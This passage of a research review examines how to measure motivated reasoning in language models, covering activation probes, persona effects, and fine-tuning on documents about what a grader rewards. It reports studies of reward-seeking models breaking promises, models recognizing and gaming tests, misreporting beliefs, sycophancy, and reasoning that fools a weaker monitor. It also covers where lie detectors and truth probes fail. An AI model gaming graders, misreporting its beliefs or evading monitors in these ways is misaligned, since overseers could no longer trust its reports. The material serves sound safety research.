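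To serve as a motive in these experiments, a state must make the model choose some outcomes over others and be active while the model handles the evidence. The experimenter must also be able to reverse the state's direction without changing the evidence or the prior. The model doesn't have to feel anything to meet these requirements, and feelings that never affected its choices would be useless for this purpose. Whether a model feels anything matters for its welfare, but experimenters can run the experiment without knowing.

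### Preferences and emotions in a model's activations

Some evidence for such a state comes from *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a study of Gemma-3-27B. This is an open-weight model from Google, which means that anyone can download it and inspect its activations. The researchers repeatedly showed it two tasks and let it choose which to complete. From its choices among 10,000 tasks, they gave each task a score μ such that:

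P(chooses A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so equal scores mean a 50% chance of choosing either task. The model strongly preferred mathematics and fiction, and avoided harmful requests. The researchers then trained a linear probe to predict a task's score from the activations the model produced when it read that task alone. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the scores at 0.86.

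A probe could achieve this by recognizing mathematics rather than a preference for it. The researchers therefore trained probes on eleven topics and tested them on a twelfth, and the correlation was still 0.82. Using a general-purpose text-embedding model in place of Gemma's activations gave only 0.35. They also told Gemma that it loved or hated subjects such as cheese. On tasks about those subjects, the change in the original probe's score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the model's choices. The probe failed for a sadistic persona (−0.16), so it does not detect every kind of preference. Adding the probe's direction to the activations shifted choices between closely matched tasks by about 17 percentage points, whereas random directions had almost no effect.

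These preferences are about which tasks to do, but motivated reasoning requires a preference about what is true. A model that likes mathematics has no reason to prefer that a particular bridge be safe. An experiment could link the two by telling the model that it will write fiction next if the bridge is safe and process harmful requests if it isn't, then swapping the tasks in a separate context. The scores would let the experimenter adjust the stakes. Two tasks with equal scores give the model no reason to prefer either answer, while a difference of 1.28 means it would choose the higher-scoring task 90% of the time. If the preference affects the model's judgment of the bridge, the bias should grow with the difference in scores. A null result would be hard to interpret, though, because the model might not treat the promised task as real.

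Models also represent emotions. In Gemma 3 1B, a much smaller model, the two largest axes of variation among the average activations for twelve emotions roughly match pleasantness and arousal, which psychologists often use to classify feelings, though each average comes from only two stories. In 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic found directions for emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and showed that they influence behavior such as sycophancy and blackmail. A model needs some representation of sadness to write about a sad character, so finding one does not show that anything matters to the model itself. The influence on behavior is better evidence, because it shows that these representations do more than describe characters.

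The closest thing to a motive may be a model's representation of whatever scored it during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic on its model Claude Fable 5. In that report, probes showed that the model distinguished environments that were easier to cheat in from harder ones, and steering against its representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered the reward it earned. Anthropic was studying the model's behavior, but an experimenter could look for the same representation while a model assesses evidence.

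### Whether a model has a self-image to protect

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that language models, now old ones, rated their own summaries above others that human readers considered equally good. Models that were better at recognizing their own text showed a stronger bias. The bias could come from a self-image, something like pride, or the models may give high ratings to whatever text they find most probable, which includes their own. To test this, an experimenter could show a model the same summaries with true and false author labels. The labels should change the ratings if the bias comes from a self-image, but not if it comes from the probability of the text.

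Lehr and colleagues tried more directly to find a self. They had GPT-4o, then a current OpenAI model, write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a control essay on the normal distribution. They then told it to set the essay aside and rate Putin's leadership according to its true view. In the first study, with 50 essays of each type, the ratings that followed favorable and unfavorable essays were almost 3.8 standard deviations apart, which is enormous by human standards.

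Text in a prompt tends to influence whatever a model writes next, so this result needs no self to explain it. Lehr and colleagues reasoned that such carry-over should not depend on whether the model had a choice. In a second study they ordered GPT-4o to write some essays. For the others they said that it could choose freely, but that one type would be more useful because they already had plenty of the other. The average ratings, in standard deviations from the overall mean, were:

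| Essay | Ordered to write it | Offered a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable to Putin | 0.846 | 1.241 |
| Control | −0.100 | 0.005 |
| Unfavorable to Putin | −0.913 | −1.081 |

The gap between favorable and unfavorable essays was 1.76 when GPT-4o was told which to write and 2.32 when it was given a choice, so about three quarters of the effect appeared without a choice. Lehr and colleagues attribute the rest to something like human cognitive consistency. They had Claude 3.5 rate the essays, and differences in quality did not explain the effect of choice.

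Cummins and colleagues disagree in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They show that an essay's slant shifts GPT-4o's ratings whether or not GPT-4o wrote the essay, and point out that small, seemingly irrelevant features of a prompt can have large effects. Lehr and colleagues answer in *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025) that they claimed only that the model mimics dissonance, not that it is sentient. They also argue that new data refute their critics' evidence.

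The critics' point about authorship is stronger than a general appeal to how models work. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff object to dismissing models as "just" next-token predictors without saying which capacity they lack. Calling the GPT-4o result an effect of the context similarly explains little, because everything in a prompt affects a model through its context. Cummins and colleagues give a more specific explanation, that the essay's slant has an effect regardless of who wrote it. This explains the carry-over well but leaves open why offering a choice increased it.

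In their replication with human participants, Vaidis and colleagues found no effect of choice, so GPT-4o matched the textbook account of dissonance better than people did. GPT-4o may well have learned the published pattern from decades of articles about free choice and attitude change. The wording could also be responsible, since the offer of a choice came with an explanation of which essay the requesters needed, and GPT-4o may have answered to suit them. In either case, the GPT-4o experiment could not have measured motivated reasoning as defined here, because it asked for an attitude and presented no new evidence whose weight a motive could change.

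There is also some evidence that models lack a stable self-image. *Simulated Selfhood in LLMs* reports that models often contradict themselves in factual claims about themselves. An experimenter would do better to create a preference in a model than to rely on it having a self-image to protect. Adapting the pill study or self-affirmation to models is only a proposal, and probably not a promising one. If a model became more open to evidence after writing about its best qualities, it might only be reproducing an effect described in its training data.

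### Training opposite preferences

Howe and Carroll used reinforcement learning to create preferences in Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model. One set of questions offered a choice between a guaranteed middling outcome and a gamble, which was better on average in some questions and worse in others. Another set offered a choice between a reward now and a larger one later. They rewarded one copy of the model for recommending the gamble and another for recommending the safe option. Likewise, they rewarded one copy for recommending the immediate reward and another for recommending the delayed one. In each of ten rounds, they sampled 16 answers to every question and trained the copy toward the highest-scoring answer and away from the lowest-scoring one.

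As training went on, all the copies more often disregarded the opposing principles they read at test time, and their reasoning became more strained. For example, one model argued that principles favoring caution allowed the gamble, and another argued that principles favoring boldness allowed the safe choice.

Training one copy of Llama toward gambles and another toward safe options rules out the possibility that the strained arguments appear just because gambles are easier to argue for or because Llama already leaned toward them. Either would produce strained arguments for the gamble in the first copy but not for the safe option in the second. Howe and Carroll also trained a model to comply with harmful requests and then told it to be harmless, but they did not train a copy in the opposite direction, so their result does not rule out similar explanations.

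They measured motivated reasoning by having another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, score each chain of thought from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of them independently scored 50 examples, matching the judge exactly on 27 and coming within one point on 46. This agreement shows that the judge applied the scale much as a person would, but not that the scale measures bias in how the model weighed anything. The judge had access to the principles, and its scores rose as the models broke them more often, so it may partly have been scoring whether the model broke the principles.

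Howe and Carroll asked an untrained copy of Llama to monitor whether each answer followed the principles. In a growing number of cases, it correctly identified a violation when it saw only the answer but approved the same answer after also reading the reasoning. The trained models' arguments had persuaded the kind of dispassionate observer that Kunda describes. A larger monitor almost never made this mistake.

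It is less clear what the training installed. The model might have acquired a preference for risky outcomes, or only a habit of recommending whatever the question describes as a gamble. It might even have learned that gambles are the correct answer, in which case the training changed its prior. A proposed extension would deal with the prior by giving both copies the same evidence about whether a gamble will pay off, and comparing how far each one moves:

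D = (after − before, risk-trained copy) − (after − before, safety-trained copy)

All four terms are in log-odds. Suppose the risk-trained copy moves from 60% to 80% and the safety-trained copy from 40% to 55%. Their updates are 0.98 and 0.61, so D is 0.37, and the 20-point difference between their starting points does not count toward it. If both copies updated by Bayes' rule and treated the evidence as equally reliable, D would be zero. The experimenter would have to check the second condition separately, because training could also have changed how much weight each copy gives to good news about gambles.

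### Changing what a model believes its grader wants

Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs about what would satisfy its preferences, but not the preferences themselves. They were studying reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers during reinforcement learning.

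Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI leaders who value honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

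The models were an early and a late checkpoint from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The early checkpoint broke its promise 40% of the time when its documents said that the grader rewarded task completion, and 24% of the time when they said that it rewarded honesty. For the late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%. In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.75 to about 4.2. Højmark and colleagues use log-odds for their main coding experiments because a difference in percentages has little room to grow when one rate is close to 0% or 100%.

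Both versions of the documents reduced promise-breaking in the early checkpoint, so they seem to have made honesty more prominent in general. In the late checkpoint, documents about a grader that rewards task completion left the rate of promise-breaking roughly unchanged. Most of the gap between the two copies therefore came from the other copy, which became honest when it learned that honesty was rewarded.

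The comparison between checkpoints resembles Kunda's caffeine experiment. The article in that experiment was about women's health, so men had nothing to fear from it. Similarly, documents about the grader had much less effect on a model that was less interested in the grader's approval. The documents describe which conduct will earn that approval, but the model must already be interested in it. The analogy is imperfect because the checkpoints also differ in capability, and perhaps in how well they apply what they learned from the documents.

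Two details of the method would be useful in experiments on belief. First, the documents describe the preferences of the grader and the leadership but never how a model responds to them, so the copies have no example to imitate. This guards against the problem with personas, where a model may only be acting out a description. Second, the documents give the conflicting preferences of two authorities. In early trials they described only one, and a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership inferred from documents about a coding style required by European law that the leadership must want that style too. Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer. Stating both preferences gives the model less reason to infer that pleasing one authority will please the other.

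They trained copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or the leadership, then tested the method on them. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each copy was trying to please. They acknowledge that some unnoticed difference between the sets of documents could still favor one authority.

### Participants who guess the purpose of the experiment

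Højmark and colleagues had two reasons not to state the incentive in the prompt, even though that would have been much easier. Many of the claims they wanted the model to believe were implausible, such as OpenAI's leadership insisting on a particular kind of quotation mark, and the model would probably not believe them if it read them in a prompt. A capable model might also recognize the prompt as a test and do what it thinks the evaluator wants.

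One model that recognized the test reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that choice. Another concluded that the grader's stated preference was a trap. The first example is especially problematic because a model optimizing only for its score would look loyal to users. Recognizing the test could therefore reverse the result as well as add noise.

Psychologists have long had a similar problem with people. Cohen and colleagues worried that students would resist the report on the death penalty if they knew it was meant to persuade them, so they presented the study as research on memory. They also offered students a choice between that report and a dull article on linguistics. When two students picked linguistics, the experimenter pretended to have lost the article. Cohen and colleagues still had to discard data from four students who suspected the study was about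 persuasion and one who doubted the report was real.

An experimenter could likewise discard any run in which a model mentions being tested. This is risky if suspicion is more common in one condition, since the remaining runs would no longer be comparable. Croyle and Cooper criticize a 1967 dissonance experiment for excluding seven people, six of them from the condition that was supposed to produce dissonance. Models may also have suspicions they never write down. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor reading the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. It would be safer to report results for all runs and then show whether they change when the runs that mention testing are left out.

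Fine-tuning on documents removes the most obvious clue that the model is being tested, but the task itself may still be a clue. An artificial choice between a promise and a finished program could resemble a test even if the prompt never mentions a grader.

### Moving from conduct to belief

Howe and Carroll measured written reasoning, and Højmark and colleagues measured conduct, but neither team measured whether a motive changed what a model believed. In the promise experiment, the late checkpoint often stated the choice openly in its chain of thought, which looks more like knowingly breaking a promise than having persuaded itself that no promise existed.

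A version of the document experiment that measures belief is still a proposal. One copy of a model would learn that its grader gives higher scores to reports that find a chemical safe, and another copy would learn that the grader gives higher scores to reports that find a chemical dangerous. Both would then read the same ambiguous data about a new chemical and state the probability that it is safe. To avoid belief transfer, the documents would also have to state that the grader's preference has nothing to do with the facts. Otherwise, a model that learned that the grader rewards findings of safety could reasonably infer that most chemicals are safe. If the two copies still gave different probabilities, the experimenter would have to find out whether they believed different things or were only telling the grader what it rewards.

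## Reading a model's belief separately from its answer

Suppose the copy whose grader rewards findings of safety gives the new chemical a 70% chance of being safe, and the other copy gives it 45%. The copies could have different beliefs, or they could be misreporting what they believe to suit their graders.

To find out, the experimenter needs a second measurement, taken from the activations, of how far the model represents the claim as true. There are four possible results:

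| Stated probability | Internal estimate | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with the wish | Changes with the wish | Motivated reasoning, if the evidence and the prior stayed fixed |
| Changes with the wish | Stays the same | Misreporting |
| Stays the same | Changes with the wish | A hidden bias, or a probe that detects the wish itself |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | No effect, or a wish too weak to have one |

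Models do sometimes misreport their beliefs. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes reasoning models that, under sustained pressure to change their answers, sometimes keep a correct chain of thought but give a wrong final answer. In 84% of these cases, the correct letter was still the most probable of the four options just before the model wrote its answer. These are output probabilities, so they show that the switch came late but not what the activations represented.

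A model's answer can also differ from its belief by chance, because models usually pick each token at random in proportion to its probability. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, asked two models yes-or-no questions about an equipment log. When the sampling rule allowed the false answer, about one in five sampled answers was false. In some of these cases, the model had given the true answer a higher probability. Experimenters should therefore record the probabilities as well as the sampled answer.

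### Predicting whether a hint will change the answer

Mirtaheri and Belkin, whose hinted questions came up earlier, tried to detect motivated reasoning directly from activations. They asked each question once without a hint and once for every option with a hint pointing to it, then sorted the responses under three labels:

| Label | Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated | Another option | The hinted option |
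| Resistant | Another option | The same as without the hint |
| Aligned | The hinted option | The hinted option |

The experiments used three small open-weight models, Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B. The questions came from four benchmarks: MMLU (academic subjects), AQuA (algebra), ARC-Challenge (science) and CommonsenseQA. A "sycophancy" hint was a statement that an expert had indicated an answer. A "consistency" hint inserted the answer as the model's own earlier reply, followed by a request to explain its reasoning. A "metadata" hint put the answer inside a tag that marked it as correct.

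Consistency hints changed answers most often, and metadata hints least often. Hints changed answers least on algebra and much more on common-sense questions. This fits Kunda's point about ambiguous evidence, but a reader with no preferred answer would also rely more on a hint when unsure.

Mirtaheri and Belkin then trained probes on the residual stream. For the sycophancy and metadata hints, they left out every response whose chain of thought contained the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata", so that the probe had to find an influence the model had not mentioned. They mainly used a nonlinear probe called a Recursive Feature Machine, which compares a new activation h with each training example h′:

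similarity(h, h′) = exp(−(1/L) √((h − h′)ᵀ M (h − h′)))

The matrix M sets how much each direction in activation space contributes to the distance between h and h′, and L sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The probe predicts a label from a weighted sum of these similarities. After each fit, the method finds the directions that affect the prediction most and gives them more weight in M. Mirtaheri and Belkin repeated the fitting and reweighting ten times. The resulting probe usually beat a linear probe, although the linear probe did better on Llama at the end of its reasoning.

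Just before the model wrote any reasoning, probes on its last layer separated motivated cases from all others with an AUC of 65–82%. AUC is the probability that a probe scores a random motivated case above a random case of another kind, so guessing gives 50%. The probes could therefore partly predict whether a hint would change the answer. An earlier workshop paper, *Detecting Motivated Reasoning in the Internal Representations of Language Models*, found that probes could predict this early in Qwen2.5-7B's chain of thought.

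For comparison, GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, read the prompt, the whole chain of thought and the answer, and judged whether the hint was responsible for the answer. This test used only motivated and aligned cases, which all end in the hinted answer. Probes applied before the reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano, and probes applied at the end did better, though only slightly for Llama. The comparison favors the probes somewhat, because they were trained on thousands of labeled examples from the same benchmarks, while GPT-5-nano received only instructions. A text classifier trained on the same labels would be a fairer baseline.

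Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained a probe to identify which option the hint pointed to. For Qwen on MMLU questions with an expert's hint, the probe's accuracy at layer 20 was 99% at the start of the chain of thought, fell close to the 25% expected by chance in the middle, and rose to 95% at the end. They suggest that Qwen re-engages with the hint as it approaches its answer.

The probe's accuracy at the end of the reasoning was high even when Qwen's final answer did not follow the hint. The activations therefore carry information about the hint even when it doesn't change the answer. This means the probe's accuracy can't be fully explained by its detecting the answer Qwen was about to give, which is often the hinted one. The model still has access to the hint when accuracy falls in the middle of the reasoning, because the hint's tokens remain in the prompt and later tokens can attend to them.

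### What the "motivated" label leaves open

The label records that the model would have answered differently without the hint. A model that was persuaded by the expert gets the same label as one that still represented its original answer as correct but went along with the expert anyway. A probe trained on these labels can't distinguish these cases. The hints also make no option desirable, so the probe can't identify a wish.

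The probe may not even detect the hint's influence. Consider a probe that detects only whether the hinted option is correct. Suppose that a model answers 70% of four-option questions correctly without a hint, and is equally likely to give way to correct and incorrect hints. For each question, one of the four hints matches the model's original answer, so the hinted option is correct in 70% of aligned cases. The other three hints point to the correct option only when the model was originally wrong, which makes 0.3 correct hints out of three, or 10%. If the probe labels a case motivated whenever the hinted option is wrong, it will catch 90% of motivated cases and mislabel 30% of aligned ones:

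AUC = ½ (1 + 0.90 − 0.30) = 0.80

This would be a fairly good score for a probe with no information about whether the hint affected the model. Mirtaheri and Belkin acknowledge that models may process correct and misleading hints differently. Using only hints that point to wrong options would prevent the probe from using any such difference as a shortcut.

These studies also don't show whether the features their probes use play any causal role. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that a user's stated opinion reaches the last prompt token several layers before the model retrieves an answer, and that it biases the retrieval. Evidence for a causal effect like this requires interventions such as patching, which a later section covers.

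### Whether models believe the characters they play

A truth probe is trained on statements labelled true or false, regardless of how the model will behave. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) used truth probes on models playing historical characters. The results are relevant to the persona experiments described earlier, in which models gave biased answers but may only have been acting.

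For each of 15 characters, Sturgeon and colleagues had another model write 120 false statements that the character would have believed ("era-believed") and 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected ("era-false"). Charles Darwin, for example, would have accepted that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. All the statements are false, so if playing Darwin changes what a model represents as true, the model should represent the era-believed statements as more true relative to the era-false ones.

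They gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B these characters by describing the character in the prompt, supplying biographical questions and answers, fine-tuning the model on 300 answers in character, or using Open Character Training, a longer procedure that also trains the model on self-descriptions written in character. For comparison, they studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects.

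Raw probe scores are hard to compare between models, so they calibrated them:

z = (s − average for false statements) / (average for true statements − average for false statements)

Here s is the raw score, and both averages come from statements known to be true or false. The rescaled score is 0 for a typical falsehood and 1 for a typical truth.

They also ran two behavioral tests. In each, they inserted the false claim as the model's own earlier statement. They then either challenged it ("Are you sure? Many experts disagree.") or asked a question whose answer depended on it. The results for Llama were:

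| Training | Calibrated shift | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The +0.12 is a gain relative to era-false statements, so it isn't strictly comparable with the other two shifts. Llama identified itself as the character in 98% of tests, so the small shift after fine-tuning on a character did not come from a failure to play the part. A model can apparently express a character's beliefs fluently while its representation of truth hardly changes. This makes acting a more plausible explanation for the earlier persona results, although those experiments used different models and tasks.

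The kind of training may not explain all of the gap between +0.05 and +0.28. The larger figure is for statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible, the category that moved most. Ordinary factual errors moved by only 0.01 in the same model. Sturgeon and colleagues also trained models on Ada Lovelace's character with as many examples as they had used for emergent misalignment. With about 7,000 examples, Llama's shift was 0.17 for Lovelace and 0.44 for emergent misalignment. With 4,000 examples, Qwen showed almost no shift for either.

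The behavioral tests partly measure stubbornness. Models with emergent misalignment defended false claims at high rates in every category, including plain factual errors. Still, Llama defended harmful falsehoods more often than truths (56% versus 35%), which stubbornness alone wouldn't explain. For models fine-tuned on characters, probe scores were modestly related to behavior. The models defended about 7% of statements whose probe scores were one standard deviation below average, and 27% of those one standard deviation above.

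A character's biography can also change probe scores for reasons unrelated to the character. In Llama, 32 facts about the right person raised the scores of era-believed statements relative to era-false ones by 0.88 on an uncalibrated scale. Facts about the other characters raised them by 0.67, and encyclopedia-style text by about 0.33. About three quarters of the effect appeared with the wrong biographies, perhaps because any old-fashioned context raises the scores of old-fashioned claims. In Qwen, only the right biography had a positive effect. An experiment on wishes would need a similar control, such as a context that ties the same stakes to something other than the claim.

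### Rotation of the truth direction

Fine-tuning can change which direction in activation space separates truth from falsehood, and a probe trained on the original model may then give misleading scores. Sturgeon and colleagues measured this change as the cosine similarity between the old and new probe directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. It was 0.58 after fine-tuning that caused emergent misalignment and about 0.97 after fine-tuning on a character.

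These two figures come from different layers of Llama. At layer 56, the cosine was 0.82 for fine-tuning on a character, 0.58 for emergent misalignment and 0.40 for Open Character Training. Open Character Training rotated the direction most but shifted statements less than emergent misalignment did, so rotation is a poor measure of how much a model's beliefs have changed.

Sturgeon and colleagues retrained the probe for each fine-tuned model, then checked the shifts from emergent misalignment with the original probe. For denials of historical atrocities, the shift in Llama was 0.29 with the retrained probe and 0.48 with the original, so retraining had not created it.

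### How truth probes pick up the wrong cue

The most serious problem for experiments on motivation is that a truth probe might detect the answer a model is expected to give. If so, its score will change whenever a reward changes the expected answer, and misreporting will look like a change of belief.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrates this with a game. The prompt gives a model a secret value of 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true value and the prescribed answer are always the same, so labels for one are also labels for the other. A probe trained only on these conversations could be detecting either. In conversations with rivals the two are opposites, so for the same probe:

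AUC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUC for the truth

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, a probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUC of 0.006 for the truth in conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained the true value, though the first result alone could have suggested that the model had come to represent its lies as true. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may have found only a stored copy of a value that the prompt stated outright. None of the models Jayabahu tested lied reliably enough to repeat the result when they had to work out the value for themselves.

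Role-play exposes other wrong cues that probes rely on. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models. The models answered both as ordinary assistants and as characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther. The paper defines a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. On Llama 3.3 70B, most existing probes had AUCs between 0.86 and 0.94.

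However, the false answers always followed a character prompt and the true ones never did, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. When von Klinski and colleagues placed both kinds of answer after the same character prompt, the score of a detector that asks the model "Did you lie?" fell from 0.90 to 0.33. The score of another detector trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest fell from 0.86 to 0.44.

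Three tests set truth against another property to find out what the probes were detecting. In one, the false answer was more probable; in another, the character privately held a false belief; and in the last, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction. For example, the prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to choose between "(13)" and "[11]". All but one of the existing probes scored below chance on the formatting test, some of them far below, so they tended to rate false answers that followed the instruction as truer than correct answers that broke it. This matters in an experiment with a grader, where the rewarded answer is usually the one that follows instructions.

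Von Klinski and colleagues built a better probe by adding training questions for which the prompt demands the wrong answer. It scored 0.976 when true and false answers followed the same character prompt. It also scored 1.000 on all three special tests, which is less impressive because they designed its training data around those tests. The tests probably don't cover every wrong cue. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" detector passed all three almost perfectly but scored only 0.17 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

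These results also weaken some of the evidence from historical characters. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probe on plain statements with no chat formatting. A similar probe in von Klinski and colleagues' study scored only 0.61 on Llama 3.3 70B when both kinds of answer followed a character prompt. When Sturgeon and colleagues checked their own probe in chat format, it still ranked true statements above false ones at layer 56 (AUC 0.92), but did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. Their layer 30 results, including the link between probe scores and defending a claim, therefore deserve less weight.

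Lies told on instruction may also differ from those a motive would produce. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports that a detector distinguished instructed lies from truthful responses with AUCs between 0.90 and 1.00, but that AUCs ranged from 0.53 to 0.72 for lies the models told without instructions.

### Checking a probe against a known belief

A direct way to test a probe is to use a model known to believe the opposite of what it says. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) points out that many models built for this purpose may not hold that opposite belief. A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might have learned only to repeat the words.

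Cooney and colleagues built 13 models whose hidden beliefs were visible in their chains of thought. One model's chain of thought identified the user as female, and its French translations used feminine forms, but it denied knowing the user's gender when asked. Detectors based on activations or output probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on lies that models were instructed to tell, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on these 13 models. (Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on lies and honest answers, so guessing scores 0.50.) A judge that read the chain of thought reached 0.82, partly because they had selected models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs.

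As they acknowledge, this kind of validation is circular. Showing that a model believes something other than what it says already requires a way to detect its lies. A probe can therefore pass tests on models whose beliefs show up elsewhere and still fail on a model whose belief does not.

*The Hypocrisy Gap* (2026) comes closest to measuring belief separately from what a model says under pressure. It trains a truth probe on neutral prompts and compares the probe's readings with the explanations models give after a user has pushed for an answer. This measure detected sycophancy with an AUC of 0.73 in a small Gemma model, but only 0.55 in a small Qwen model and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B. Pressure from a user also conveys an opinion along with any incentive to agree, so even a better result would not have isolated the effect of a wish.

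### Asking a model what it thought earlier

Asking a model afterward what it had believed can give a misleading answer. Shkolnikov told two models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE." The text up to that point was the same in every run, so each model was in the same state each time. When he later asked each model which option it had chosen, its answers varied across the ten options, so it could not have made the choice earlier.

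In another condition, the prompt told the model which option was its secret choice. When asked for its choice, the model gave that option a probability of about 99.9%. When Shkolnikov asked for the chosen option's value instead of its number, both models recovered it in all 160 cases, so they could retain a secret choice if they had one.

Luo and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked models about a secret choice and interpreted changes in the answers as drifting beliefs. Shkolnikov's results undermine that interpretation, because the answers drifted similarly when no choice existed and hardly at all when the prompt had established one. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion about a code-breaking game. A chat model whose only memory is the visible conversation has nowhere to store a secret number, though a model with hidden reasoning or an external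 tool could store one.

The criticism leaves open whether models have beliefs. A model whose states are identical across runs cannot have made a different secret choice in each one, but those states could still represent a particular chemical as probably safe. In experiments on motivation, asking "How safe did you think it was before you read the data?" adds new text to a context that already contains the data and the wish, so the answer may reflect all three.

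Explanations have the same weakness. The models' explanations supported whichever option had been sampled, even though the reasons they gave could not have caused the choice.

Experimenters can avoid the problem by copying the conversation at the point of interest and asking the question in the copy, using the same wording in every condition. They can also save the activations at the last token of the evidence and apply the probe to them. A question asked afterward doesn't affect the probe's reading, because later tokens cannot change earlier activations.

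### A procedure for measuring belief under a wish

A full experiment of this kind is still a proposal. It would start by training a truth probe on statements unrelated to the wish. The model should know whether these statements are true, which *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) checks by asking for the model's answer before the prompt mentions anyone's opinion. Jayabahu's result means that the training set also needs prompts that call for false answers, so that the expected answer is not always the true one.

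The experimenter would then calibrate the probe separately in each condition, using known truths and falsehoods placed after the same text about the wish. Otherwise a general change in the scores could be mistaken for a change in belief. In the study by Sturgeon and colleagues, describing a character in the prompt lowered Llama's raw scores at layer 30 by 2.38 for obvious truths, 1.88 for era-false statements and 0.91 for era-believed ones. Era-believed statements therefore gained 0.97 relative to era-false ones, although their raw scores alone would suggest that Llama had become less convinced of what its character believed.

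With calibrated scores, the effect of the wish on the internal estimate is:

D = z(claim, when its truth is welcome) − z(claim, when its truth is unwelcome)

The experimenter would calculate the same difference for the stated log-odds. If the stated log-odds change and D is close to zero, the model is probably misreporting. To conclude this, the experimenter must also show that the probe can detect a change of belief about the claim. Truth probes are trained on settled facts, so they may not distinguish a 45% chance that a chemical is safe from a 70% chance. A simple check is to add strong evidence and see whether z moves in the right direction. Measuring the size of an update with a probe is harder, and a later section discusses it.

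If the experiment creates the motive by fine-tuning, the experimenter should retrain the probe on each copy and report results from both the retrained and original probes, because either can mislead on its own. When Jayabahu changed only the wording of the instructions to one Llama model, a retrained probe scored 0.080 for the truth in conversations with rivals and the original probe scored 0.986. Both had been perfect in conversations with allies. In a different task, the original probe fell to 0.282, while a retrained one reached 1.000. A result that appears with both probes is more credible. If the probes disagree, that is a reason to examine the training data before drawing any conclusion about belief.

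Shuffled labels provide another check. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), an older paper by John Hewitt and Percy Liang, introduced tasks with random labels that a probe can learn only by memorizing. In his review of the method, Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives their measure, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still recommends:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

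In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), for example, a probe that sorted evidence into three classes had an accuracy of 0.91 on Qwen3.5-9B with real labels and 0.33 with shuffled ones. The difference, 0.58, is the probe's selectivity. If the shuffling gives each sentence its own random label, almost any probe will score at chance on new sentences, however much it has memorized. To expose memorization, each chemical should keep the same random label in every sentence that mentions it, in both the training and test sets.

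A probe with high selectivity may still respond to wording. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) therefore compares its activation probes with classifiers that see only the text, including one based on keywords, because the word "user" is common in passages where a model gives in to a user. In the chemical experiment, the experimenter could train a word-count classifier on the same true and false statements, then apply it to the complete prompts in both conditions. The claim is worded the same way in both, so if the classifier's score changes with the wish, the words that describe the stakes resemble those in true or false statements. The experimenter should then rewrite the description of the stakes before trusting the probe.

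## Threatening against neutral evidence

Researchers can't read activations in people as they can in a model, but they can measure brain activity indirectly with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow the activity of nearby nerve cells. Neuroscientists have used fMRI to compare how people's brains respond to threatening evidence, meaning evidence against a conclusion they have a motive to keep, and to neutral evidence. An experimenter could easily set up the same comparison in a model but could also easily misread the result.

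### Partisans and contradictory politicians

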